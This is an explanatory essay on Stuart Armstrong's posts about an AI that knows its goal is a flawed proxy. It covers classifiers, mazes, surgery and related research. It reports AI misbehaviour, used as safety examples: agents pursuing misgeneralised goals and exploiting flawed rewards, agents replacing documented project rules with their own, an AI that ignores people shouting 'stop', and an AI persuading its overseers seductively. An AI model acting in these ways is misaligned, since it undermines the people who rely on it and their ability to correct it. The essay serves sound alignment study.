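# Stuart Armstrong's "If I were a well-intentioned AI": how an AI that wants to do right might read a flawed goal

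## The question, and an image classifier with imperfect labels

Stuart Armstrong's *If I were a well-intentioned AI* is a series of four posts about a basic problem in AI safety. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so the goal they give a machine only approximates the one they have in mind. Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began the series in January 2020 on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked sites where people who work on the problem discuss it. Much of that work concerns what the designers should do. Armstrong asks what the machine could do if it knew that its goal was flawed and wanted to serve the real one. He applies the question to an image classifier, a robot in a maze, a cancer treatment and a division of a company.

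A few terms recur in all four cases. Suppose a town wants its residents to read more and, since nobody can watch them read, counts library loans. More reading is the *true goal*, and the loan count is a *proxy*, a number that stands in for it. For years the two rise and fall together. Then the town ties each branch's budget to its loans, and librarians halve the loan period and log every renewal as a new loan. The count doubles, but people read no more. This is *Goodhart's law*: a proxy that tracked the true goal stops tracking it once someone optimises the proxy. Now suppose a branch starts lending power drills. Nobody can tell from the old records how drill loans relate to reading, because every recorded loan was a book. Drills are *out of distribution*, which for an AI means unlike the examples in its training. Goodhart's law and out-of-distribution problems often occur together, especially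 in what the third post calls extremal Goodhart, where extreme proxy scores occur only in situations unlike those in which the proxy and the goal agreed.

Armstrong's imagined AI wants to achieve the true goal, knows that it has been given a proxy, and knows about Goodhart's law. But it lacks knowledge of human values, so it cannot work out what its designers must have meant. Armstrong calls it "well-intentioned but ignorant". He expects the exercise to be useful because many problems in the field are broadly similar: someone has specified a goal roughly, the specification looks fine, and it turns out to allow something dangerous. A remedy that works for one problem may therefore have similar versions that work for others.

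The method carries a warning from its inventor. Armstrong had often cautioned people against treating AIs as if they were human, since the habit misleads them about what goes on inside the system, hides some ways it can fail and makes them think they understand it better than they do. Here he does it deliberately, and calls the result "major anthropomorphisation". The price is that someone must check each insight against real AI systems, and check in particular that the author has not slipped his own knowledge of human values into the machine's head. (Whether a real AI would have such good intentions is a further matter, which comes up with the company division.)

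### Rewards as evidence

The AI's first step comes from *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017). In their example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a terrain recogniser on them and writes a reward that depends on its output. If the robot then meets lava, which was not in the training data, the recogniser's output is meaningless, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in.

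A literal-minded robot takes Alice's reward as the definition of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat it as an observation about what she wants, made in a particular setting. Alice tested her reward in a place without lava, where the robot would have behaved the same way whether the reward heavily punished lava or rewarded it. The reward she wrote is therefore no evidence of what she wants the robot to do around lava.

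In the model, a reward is a list of weights, w, with one weight for each feature of the terrain, and a path earns the sum of each weight times the amount of that feature along it. Let φ be the average feature amounts on the paths the robot takes in the training world when it follows Alice's proxy. The model assumes that Alice tends to pick proxies that work well in training: if her true weights are w, the probability that she picks this proxy is proportional to exp(β w·φ), where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Given the proxy she wrote, the robot can then use Bayes' rule to calculate a probability for each possible w. Since the training world has no lava, the lava entry in φ is zero whichever proxy she picks, so the lava weight has no effect on w·φ. The robot therefore learns a lot about the grass weight but is as uncertain about the lava weight as it was before it saw the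 proxy.

Uncertainty about the weights doesn't change the robot's behaviour if it maximises its average expected reward, because it then acts as though the average weights were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of possible weights and have the robot choose the path that does best under the worst of them. Rewards have no natural zero, so they found that the worst case had to be measured against a reference point. Of those they tried, the average feature amounts from training worked best, so a cautious robot stayed close to what had been normal when Alice was watching. They trained the robots on maps of dirt and grass and tested them on maps where lava covered 5 percent of the ground. The robots that reasoned about Alice's intention ran into the lava much less than those that took her reward literally.

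Another of their tests is closer to what Armstrong does with images. The robot has two sensors that agree about every patch of ground in training. In the test world, some lava patches look like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. Rewards based on either sensor fit the training equally well, so the cautious robot heads for a target on which both sensors agree.

### Dumbbells and arms

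Armstrong applies the same idea to labels as to rewards. The AI should treat the pictures that humans have labelled "dumbbell" as examples of the category they have in mind, picked in a certain context, and not as a definition of it. Applying the idea to labels makes sense because, in the lava story, the terrain recogniser failed first and the reward was then based on its error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got poorer results when they built the reward on a terrain classifier rather than on raw sensor readings, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one patch of lava for the target.

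The dumbbell case starts from a real finding. Researchers looked for the images that most strongly triggered a network that could recognise dumbbells, and got dumbbells with arms attached. Presumably almost all the training photographs showed someone holding the weight, so the network learned to treat the arm as part of the category. Ordinary testing would not reveal this, because the network can still classify its test pictures correctly. Armstrong later described a starker version in an interview for episode *18* (2022) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. In that version, every smiling face in the training set has the word "happy" written across it, and every unsmiling face has "sad". A classifier that reads the caption would score the same as one that reads the face.

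An ordinary classifier in effect measures how closely a new picture resembles the pictures under a label. Armstrong's AI instead asks which features could have distinguished the dumbbell pictures from the rest, and it finds at least two: pieces of metal with knobs on the end, and flexed arms. It can't tell which the humans meant, so it splits the category into "metal with knobs" and "flexed arms" and scores each new picture on both. The split makes no difference as long as the two scores rise together. But if a picture shows a flexed arm and no weight, the ordinary classifier would give it a high score for "dumbbell", while the AI would find a high score in one subcategory and a low score in the other, a warning that it may be about to make a mistake.

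The AI has other ways to get the warning. It can run researchers' detectors for out-of-distribution images, look for a high score that comes from an unusual pattern of neurons, or use a second model to judge whether the picture differs from the training set. It may also notice an unfamiliar picture first and then start splitting a category it had left whole.

What it does next depends on what its designers allow. If it must choose between "dumbbell" and "spaceship", it answers "dumbbell", since the arm is plainly closer to that, and attaches a red flag if it can. If it has a "don't know" option, it uses that, with a slight lean towards dumbbell. (A classifier with many categories already has such an option, since it can spread its probability evenly over all of them.) If it can ask its programmers a question, it asks which of the two subcategories it should use. The first two responses limit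 the damage, but only asking can fix the label, because the training pictures never contained the missing information. The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a similar case in which the training data doesn't cover enough examples. A classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs may have no way to infer that wild cats are cats, and the paper says it should report that the case is ambiguous where safety is at stake.

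Armstrong contrasts this range of responses with Inverse Reward Design, which in his reading "simply advocates extreme conservatism". That fits the experiments, where the robot always plans for the worst case, but it is too strong as a description of the whole paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention asking for help as one thing an uncertain robot could do. They also acknowledge that worst-case planning makes the robot avoid good surprises along with bad ones, so it would steer round a giant pot of gold as it steers round lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to the problem, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) built a method around such questions, on the ground that the original version was not enough. Armstrong's real addition is the smaller point that a classifier can often be cautious with little disruption, since a red flag on an answer disrupts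 far less than a detour or a halt. He would let humans set the degree of caution according to how much harm an error could do, though he thinks the AI might sensibly be a little more careful than they ask, because even a system that seems safe can manipulate people.

All of this depends on the AI noticing that something is wrong, and Armstrong relies largely on existing detectors for that. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize two common kinds in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. One flags a picture when the classifier is uncertain of its label, and the other when the picture's internal features are far from those of the training pictures. They argue that neither uncertainty nor feature distance is the same as unfamiliarity, and that larger models and more data don't fix the problem. For example, a classifier trained only on dumbbells and spaceships might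 be very confident that the bare arm is a dumbbell, so a detector that looks for uncertainty would miss it. Armstrong's split does better on this picture because two features can conflict sharply even when the classifier is confident overall.

Changes subtler than an arm without its dumbbell are harder to detect. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a test with an agent that had learned a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels the coin was elsewhere, and the agent could hand control to a mentor when something seemed wrong. Two established kinds of detector did no better than calling the mentor at random. A much simpler rule did better by calling the mentor whenever the agent's probability for its most likely action fell below a threshold, though Plaut rates even the best methods as moderate successes. He suspects that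 a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually build detectors for.

### The panda and the gibbon

Armstrong's other image is a photograph of a panda with faint, carefully chosen noise added. People still see a panda, but the classifier labels it "gibbon". *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains how such pictures, known as *adversarial examples*, come about. To train a network, engineers calculate how to adjust its internal numbers so that it does better on an image. An attacker can do the same kind of calculation for the image's pixels, to find out whether making each one lighter or darker would make the network do worse. Changes too small for people to notice are enough to make the classifier give the wrong answer.

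The well-intentioned classifier has some defences against adversarial images. It can generate extreme adversarial images of its own and check whether a new picture shares features with them. An unduly high score in one category is a clue that a picture is adversarial, as is an odd pattern of neurons behind the score. Some detectors of out-of-distribution images also catch adversarial ones. But the attacker may know all this and have full access to the classifier, including its detectors, so Armstrong suggests that the AI consider randomising key parts of its checks or falling back on extreme caution. It should also ask a human when it can.

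None of these defences can establish that the picture is not of a gibbon. The AI can find only a pattern of small-scale variation unlike anything in its other images. Humans might see that pattern too, and it might be what they mean by "gibbon". Calling the change "adversarial" implies that people ignore it, and a classifier that detects fine texture better than we do cannot learn that by studying itself. *Inverse Reward Design* does not solve this problem either, because its robot can be unsure how much lava matters but still needs someone to tell it.

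Humans could supply the missing fact without teaching the AI to see as they do. Armstrong proposes giving it examples of pictures that people regard as adversarial, and telling it which pictures they consider "basically identical", as evidence about which differences count. The need for such evidence fits the observation in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that current image models seem to sort pictures in somewhat non-human ways, since they fall for alterations that would not fool a person.

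### Where the parts come from

One reader, commenting under the post, thought that the dumbbell example quietly assumed human common sense. An AI that splits its category into metal and arm already divides pictures much as people do. It might just as well have arrived at "hand holding metal handle", "knobs" and "forearm", or at some nameless combination of hundreds of edge detectors. The commenter suggested that, to split the category into metal and arm, the AI may need to understand what an object is, how big objects tend to be, how one can hide part of another, and perhaps that the hand and the weight are close together in three-dimensional space. People find all this so obvious that an author can attribute it to an imagined AI without noticing.

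The objection concerns the check that Armstrong had set himself. *Magical Categories*, an essay on how machines form concepts, uses some arithmetic that shows how much room an AI has to form categories different from ours. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 65,536 possible images. A category assigns a yes or no to each one. A million labelled pictures settle a million of those answers and leave the rest open, so the AI needs something besides the labels to steer it towards the categories that people would recognise.

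Armstrong replied that this might well be a good criticism in general, and might apply to his third post, but that it did not apply to this one. "Metal with knobs" was a name for readers, and he had already noted that the AI would not necessarily know such names. The important point was that the arm picture differed from the training pictures in some way the AI could detect, whatever parts it used. The commenter answered that to detect unfamiliar images in the way humans require, the AI needs a sense of what is normal that resembles the human one, and that adversarial examples succeed where the two differ.

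The reply succeeds for the bare arm. Suppose the AI has broken its dumbbell pictures into forty nameless patterns that nearly always occur together, and is then given a picture with only fifteen of them. It can flag the picture, or answer "don't know", without knowing what an arm is. But the commenter has the stronger argument about unfamiliarity in general. Every new photograph differs from the old ones in some way, such as the light, the wallpaper or the make of camera. An AI that flagged every difference would be useless, so it needs a standard for which differences matter, and the panda example shows that this standard depends partly on what humans can see.

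The reply is weakest where the AI would ask its programmers for help, because nobody can answer a question about pattern 12 and pattern 31. The AI could instead show them two pictures, one for each subcategory, and ask which is the dumbbell. But this works only if the subcategories separate the metal from the arm. If each picture shows half a weight and half a forearm, neither answer would help the AI tell the two apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their robot, which can recover Alice's intention only if something close to it is among the rewards it considers. If they had described the terrain to the robot as raw colour values, probably no weighting of those values would have matched what she wanted. Armstrong has since made the choice of suitable concepts a separate problem in the research programme he sets out in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026).

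## A maze where training fits several goals

Unlike a classifier, which gives a wrong answer when it has the wrong category, a robot with the wrong goal acts on it. The robot in Armstrong's *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (2020) has learned to go through mazes to a red door. In training, the door was always the only red thing in the maze, and each run ended when the robot reached it. The robot is now in a maze where the only door is blue and the only red thing is a window.

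The robot's training fits at least three targets: a red door, any door, or any red object. Because each run stopped at the door, the robot also can't tell whether the reward was for reaching the target or for each turn spent there. That makes six *candidate reward functions*, different goals that fit the training data equally well. Armstrong considers the three that reward staying at the target less likely than the three that reward reaching it.

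The new maze has no red door, so the robot can't earn either of the candidate rewards that involve one and can ignore both. It should therefore visit both the blue door and the red window. If it has reached both and the run hasn't ended, it can also ignore the candidates that reward reaching them, because they are either wrong or already satisfied. The remaining candidates reward staying by the door or staying by the window. The robot can't do both, so it stays forever by whichever is more likely to be rewarded.

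Which to visit first depends on the layout of the maze as well as the odds. Armstrong gives no numbers, so here is an invented example that ignores the rewards for staying. Suppose "any door" is 60 percent likely to be right and "any red object" 40 percent. The door is 6 steps away, the window is 2 steps away, and there are 8 steps between them. The correct target pays 1, and each step of delay multiplies that by 0.9. The two routes have these expected values:

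- Window first: 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.53
- Door first: 0.6 × 0.9⁶ + 0.4 × 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.41

The robot should go to the less likely target first because it is so close. The door would have to be about 76 percent likely before it was worth visiting first.

If the robot can ask which reward is right, Armstrong would have it ask, and give up some reward for the answer if necessary. In the example, a robot that knew the answer from the start would expect a reward of 0.6 × 0.9⁶ + 0.4 × 0.9² ≈ 0.64, so the answer is worth up to 0.11. The robot should wait one step for it but not two. The answer is worth so little because a wrong first guess only leads to a detour. A robot that had to choose where to stand forever would gain much more from asking.

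### When one goal should get everything

The robot abandons the window forever because the door is slightly more likely. Armstrong had defended this kind of choice, which may seem wrong, two months earlier in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019). In his example, a robot moves along a row of squares. One candidate reward gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot thinks the first reward is 50.1 percent likely and the second 49.9 percent. To get the most reward on average, it should go left and stay there forever.

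Armstrong argues that even someone who cared only about the right square should accept the robot's rule of always committing to the favourite, although the result looks like a typical Goodhart failure. Before she knows the odds, her square is as likely to be the favourite as the other. Under this rule she has an even chance of getting every turn, whereas if the robot divided its time equally, she would be certain to get less than half, because it would waste some turns crossing the middle. She should therefore prefer the robot to commit, though she will regret it once she learns the odds.

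If people still dislike the result, Armstrong says, it is because they know something about their own goals that the example leaves out, often that those goals have diminishing returns. Suppose that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1), which is about 0.3 after ten turns and 0.18 after a hundred. Eventually another turn on the left is worth less than a trip to the right, so the best policy keeps returning to both squares forever. This is true whatever the odds, as long as both candidates have a nonzero probability. The maze robot would likewise alternate between the door and the window. Armstrong thinks human values are like this, since a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would not be as good as one with both.

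A compromise can also change the robot's choice, even without diminishing returns. Armstrong adds a square that gives a reward of 0.7 a turn if the left goal is correct and 0.5 if the right goal is. At the original odds it averages 0.60, against 0.50 for the left square, so the robot goes there. It would return to the left square only if the left goal became more than 62.5 percent likely. But a different square could make things worse. If it gives 1.5 under the left goal and -0.1 under the right goal, it averages 0.70, and the robot settles on a square that harms the right goal. Armstrong first attributed the difference to whether the combined rewards were positive or negative, until a commenter pointed out that the harmful square has the larger total. He corrected the post to say that the difference depends on whether there are middle options that give every goal something.

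He concludes that we needn't "unduly fear" Goodhart effects under four conditions:

- The AI weighs all the candidates by their probabilities and doesn't just pursue the most likely one.
- The ideal reward is among the candidates, and nothing in the learning process lowers its probability.
- The candidates are on a common scale. Otherwise a 1 percent chance of a goal that pays 100 counts as much as a certain goal that pays 1.
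- If the ideal reward has diminishing returns, the learning process explicitly includes that fact.

Armstrong thinks the second is the hardest to ensure.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that the post assumes the AI can't learn any more about the true goal. If it can, Shah wrote, maximising its current best guess is almost always worse. Armstrong agreed that things go wrong when an AI that is still learning acts as if it weren't. In the invented maze, for example, a robot that heads straight for the window does worse than one that waits a step for an answer. The four conditions are therefore about what an AI should do when it has no more questions to ask or nobody to answer them.

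Other readers doubted that an AI could get the diminishing returns right. Flo, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought they would be especially hard to predict. A commenter added that a wrong rate would bring back a milder form of the same problem. If the AI averaged over several possible rates, the goals whose returns fall most slowly would probably dominate, because pursuing them further would keep adding value. Armstrong suggested rescaling the goals to prevent this, but the AI would still have to find out how fast the returns really fall. Flo also worried that limited resources would set the goals against each other. Armstrong replied that most of the economy consists of people with limited resources who gain by trading, and that the real trouble comes from goals that are directly opposed.

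An AI can learn about its true goal from its designers' fear of Goodhart's law. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong treats the true goal as the proxy plus an unknown error. If every possible error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel out on average and the AI maximises the proxy. But if the AI learns that maximising the proxy would serve the true goal worse than some default plan, it can rule out the errors that contradict this. The remaining errors no longer cancel out, so the AI stops aiming purely at the proxy. A commenter objected that the AI might find another extreme plan that the new fact doesn't exclude. The reply was that you can't expect much from a single bit of information.

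### Whether the true goal is on the list

An AI can have the true goal on its list and still give it too little weight. Learning systems usually favour simple explanations, and what people want may not be simple. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an AI could find a person's goals by looking for the simplest explanation of her behaviour. They made the problem easier by assuming the AI already knows what she would do in every situation. It only has to split her behaviour into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a *planner*, which describes how she turns wants into actions, including her mistakes.

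Without further assumptions, any reward function fits her behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. She could therefore want anything. Choosing a cautious policy doesn't protect the AI either, because for any policy, some possible goal makes the AI's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair with the shortest computer program. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

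- She wants nothing and acts as she does anyway.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants *not* to do what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Each program needs little more than a description of her behaviour. They also show that we can't use simplicity alone to distinguish a goal from its reverse, because any sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. For example, a man who wants to be healthy but sometimes gives in to cake behaves exactly like a man who wants to be ill but is very bad at pursuing that goal.

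Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They cite the detail in human biases, disagreements about what is rational, and the long failure to find a simple theory. This part is weaker, because an explanation can be very complicated and still be the simplest way to produce very complicated behaviour. But the result about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture. To choose between a goal and its reverse, the AI needs what they call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that it can't get from observation alone.

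The maze robot's problem is easier in one way, because it receives rewards directly. A few more training mazes with blue doors and red windows would show it which target is right. The result matters more when the robot asks a person, because the answer is human behaviour, and the robot has to assume that people who say "the door" generally want the door. That assumption is safe for doors but riskier for questions about what makes a life go well.

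Armstrong has since been more hopeful that the true goal will be near the top of the list. In his 2022 interview with AXRP, he imagined an AI trained on videos of happy people. The goal that fits the training data best is to produce more such videos. But he strongly believes, though he said he had not proved it, that an AI with a good model of the world would also have little trouble finding the goal of making actual people happy.

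He also explained how new data can help an AI decide which candidates to consider. Suppose a classifier learns from pictures that have either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the classifier could use every curve in the digits as a feature. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one would then show that the top and bottom digits are worth treating separately. Similarly, the blue door and red window show the robot that colour and shape can vary independently.

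### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Ordinary training doesn't produce such a list of candidate goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks to play simple games by rewarding success, then changed the games. In a test very similar to Armstrong's maze, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and was then put in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where the red line was in the way, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a follow-up, notes that this is a mistake only if the designer intended the line to be the goal.

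Langosco and colleagues also used CoinRun, the coin game from Plaut's test. When they moved the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end of the level, the agent generally ran past it to the end. That behaviour also fits more than one goal, such as "go right" and "go to the wall", so they built levels where the agent could walk through the end wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest scores to positions at the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different wrong goals. In another game, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests and trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

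In the coin and chest games, the reward was exactly what the designers wanted, but training never separated it from an easier goal. Sometimes a little variety in training fixes this. Langosco and colleagues got much better results in CoinRun when they placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level. Variety helped less in mazes with cheese in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position around the corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the area was quite large. Designers can add the right kind of variety only if they know which features might stop occurring together outside training.

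Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to solve the coin problem without any new rewards. They first trained an agent in the usual way, with the coin on the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, and an algorithm called ACE compared what it saw there with its training. ACE produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two. Another version showed a person an image typical of each candidate, asked which was right, and trained on the one the person chose. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

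| Agent | What it did | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Moved right with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard | Pursued the goal it learned in training | 59.13% |
| Prudent | Maximised the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE with one answer | Pursued the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

This is Armstrong's maze strategy in a working system. Averaging the candidates added about 6 points to the standard agent's score, and one bit of human feedback added about 6 more. That bit helped so much because there were only two candidates and one was right, so the experiment doesn't test the condition Armstrong finds hardest. It also covers a single game, and the algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check. Armstrong and colleagues say they have shown that the problem of generalising goals is solvable, but this is much too little evidence for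 that.

### Whether current agents ask

In that experiment, the researchers built the system to ask the question. Today's AI agents, which use language models to carry out written instructions, have to notice on their own that they need to ask. They also have far more information about people than Armstrong's robot does, so one might expect them to be good at noticing this.

Models vary a lot in how often they ask users questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each of office tasks with incomplete instructions, and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, they were on average about halfway through the work.

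In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, though none from the GPT-6 family. They took 48 computer tasks and made parts of the instructions vague or left them out. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary. They ran five models in four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for 20,160 runs in all. The agents succeeded 76.5 percent of the time with full instructions, 25.0 percent with an ambiguous goal and 12.5 percent with a missing goal. The agents asked for clarification in only about one run in ten in three of the harnesses, and in about one in four in the other.

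Those success rates understate how well the agents did, because nobody answered their questions. An agent that sensibly stopped to ask about a missing goal usually counted as a failure. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised success with missing goals from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. Answers would have helped much less when the instructions left out a restriction, such as which files were off limits. The agents finished 77.5 percent of those tasks and broke an unstated rule every time. They asked so rarely that answers would have raised success only from zero to 3.2 percent. It may be unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule nobody gave it, but this case is more worrying for Armstrong's approach, because nothing stops the agent from acting on a wrong idea of what its user wants.

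*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) puts three to five separate gaps in each programming or database task and scores agents on whether they ask about the gaps without asking needless questions. Training agents on a reward based on that score improved both their questions and their success on the tasks.

Asking doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give the example of a user who asks for a module that retries failed payments. The user doesn't know that many of the "failed" payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. A careful agent could find this in the payment records. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements. The instructions covered at most two, but the agent could discover the rest from the project.

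Liu and colleagues also tested something very close to Armstrong's central idea by telling the models to treat the instruction either as a complete specification or as evidence of what the task required. For the eight strongest models, treating it as evidence raised the share of requirements met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points. But those models still fully completed only 3 to 28 percent of the tasks, compared with 61 to 83 percent when they had the full specification. The models often had relevant evidence available when they failed. In 25 of the 100 failures that Liu and colleagues examined across all twelve models tested, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In another 21, it ran a check that showed the problem but never fixed it.

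## A cancer treatment that could destroy the patient

A maze robot that misreads its goal only wastes time at a window, but in the third post Armstrong imagines an AI with a great deal of power over the world. The main danger is then *extremal Goodhart*, because a powerful AI can reach scores far more extreme than any in its training examples. Among ordinary patients, fewer cancer cells usually means better health. But the lowest possible number is zero, and destroying the patient is one sure way to reach it.

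The AI has seen examples of surgeons cutting out growths, each with a score that roughly reflects how many cancer cells remained. It can now cut with a scalpel, cut much more effectively with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid.

If the AI imitates the surgeons, it uses the scalpel. This is safe because people have seen how such operations turn out. The AI can also use the scores to copy the best of them, but it can do no better than combine the best features of past surgery. Armstrong treats imitation as a base from which to explore.

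The laser and the acid are both new, and both score higher than the scalpel, so the AI can't use the score to decide which to avoid. It therefore looks at past patients. Those with high scores tended to survive the operation, live for years afterwards and thank the surgeon. They also paid more tax, complained more about pain and were more prone to dementia. Armstrong calls this *feature distribution* a "web of connotations" around successful surgery, and has the AI raise the score while preserving this distribution. Laser patients still survive and pay tax, but patients dissolved in acid don't, so the AI chooses the laser without knowing that survival matters.

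The AI also doesn't know that dementia is bad. Dementia and tax returns are in the pattern only because patients whose operations succeed live longer, and pain is there only because patients who hear that their operation failed have other things to complain about. Armstrong admits that his AI would preserve all of this by causing some excessive pain, keeping the risk of dementia up, and prodding patients to thank it and fill in their tax returns.

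### How far to depart from the usual

Armstrong gives no numbers, so here is an invented example. Suppose the AI rates each treatment by its score minus a weight times its departure from the usual pattern:

| Treatment | Score | Departure | Rating at weight 0.1 | Rating at weight 5 | Rating at weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalpel | 80 | 0 | 80 | **80** → second | **80** → first |
| Laser | 95 | 1 | 94.9 | **90** → first | 75 |
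| Acid | 100 | 20 | **98** → first | 0 | -300 |

The AI picks the acid if the weight is low and the laser if it is between about 0.26 and 15. Above that, it goes back to the scalpel. The laser's range is wide, but it depends on the acid's departure of 20, and so on which features the AI tracks. If the AI recorded only the length of the operation and the number of cells left, the acid might have a departure of 1, like the laser. The acid would then score 5 points higher than the laser at every weight.

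This happens in practice. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared a safe agent, an agent that exploited a flawed reward and an agent trained on the true reward in each of four small grid worlds. It tested whether the third agent would rank above the other two at any weight. In one world, the third agent did not rank first at any weight in any of the 10 training runs, with either of two measures of departure or either of two kinds of agent. In the other three worlds, the result depended on the measure and the kind of agent used.

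Armstrong compares his method with a *quantiliser*, an AI that ranks ordinary actions from a trusted source, such as what surgeons do, and chooses at random from the top share instead of simply picking the highest-scoring one. Suppose one ordinary operation in 100,000 would be a disaster. If the AI chooses from the top 1 percent, each operation has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a disaster, even if every disaster scores well.

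The share is hard to choose. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the threshold as given and leaves open how an agent might set it. Armstrong argues that a feature distribution is easier to calibrate because people can comment on it. That seems right, since a doctor can object to "more dementia" but has little basis for judging "the top 1 percent". But the quantiliser's limit also covers harms nobody thought to list, while Armstrong's method protects only the features the AI has found.

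### Permission to do better

The AI can ask people which features they care about, and may learn that survival is good and that pain and dementia are bad. But it shouldn't minimise pain above all else, because that could mean drugging the patient into constant bliss. Armstrong's AI reduces pain only until other features that normally accompany a painless life, such as the general signs of a good life, begin to disappear.

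People can also tell the AI which features it may ignore, or describe imaginary operations better than any it has seen, with no cancer, no pain, a quick discharge and a low bill. This is safer than lowering the weight in the example, which would make both the acid and the laser more attractive. If the AI may ignore pain and tax, the laser's departure shrinks to almost nothing, but dissolving the patient still counts as a large one.

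Since people underestimate their own uncertainty, Armstrong adds more caution than they ask for. The AI begins with small changes, gets feedback and gradually makes larger ones. It can therefore become less cautious over time, unlike the robot in *Inverse Reward Design*, which always plans for the worst case.

He also wants the AI to distrust the approval it gets. It is better than people at finding unexpected ways to raise the score, and people more often choose options that sound appealing, so it may come to describe its plans seductively without meaning to. It should treat people's answers as noisy and biased even when it can see no bias. Its developers add to the problem if they keep only the versions they like, because that favours persuasive ones. Armstrong suggests that the AI estimate this effect by studying its predecessors' code and why it replaced them, though the same selection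 could have made it bad at noticing the effect.

### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues that good intentions of this kind don't remove the problem. His first example, in *Goodhart's Curse* on the AI alignment website Arbital, is an AI choosing among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the AI's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, but the estimates have a standard deviation of $100. No estimate is biased, yet the AI will pick a losing action about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate is usually one of the less precise ones, and more options make this worse.

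Yudkowsky objects to the obvious remedy of having the AI treat its goal as an estimate of what people want. He argues that someone has to define "treat as an estimate", and that a powerful search will magnify any error in that definition too. In his example, designers define human values by some property of human brains. A young AI is unsure what the property is, so it listens when people object. Later it scans a brain, becomes certain, and concludes that the definition requires it to feed people heroin. It then ignores anyone who shouts "stop", because it has nothing left to learn about what the definition requires. In the surgery case, the weak point would be the measure of departure, because a powerful AI would look for treatments that score well and appear normal on every feature it tracks.

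Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks this argument proves too much. Turner cares about a brother in an imperfect, human way, but doesn't expect that a much more intelligent Turner would create a future the brother deeply regretted. One reason is that Turner knows how badly it works to rate a trillion plans and carry out the top one, and so wouldn't do it. The example is good evidence that imperfect care needn't end in disaster, but it relies on a guess about a hypothetical person, and Turner's care came from evolution. It still supports Armstrong's choice to start from known operations and change them slowly, since that avoids the huge search the curse depends on.

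A commenter on the Alignment Forum argued that a careful value learner would reach similar caution by itself. People have already shaped the world to suit them, so most large changes make it worse, and the AI should expect unfamiliar states to be bad until it has strong evidence otherwise. It should also mark down uncertain estimates, and by more when it has more options. For millions of independent options, the commenter suggested subtracting about five standard deviations.

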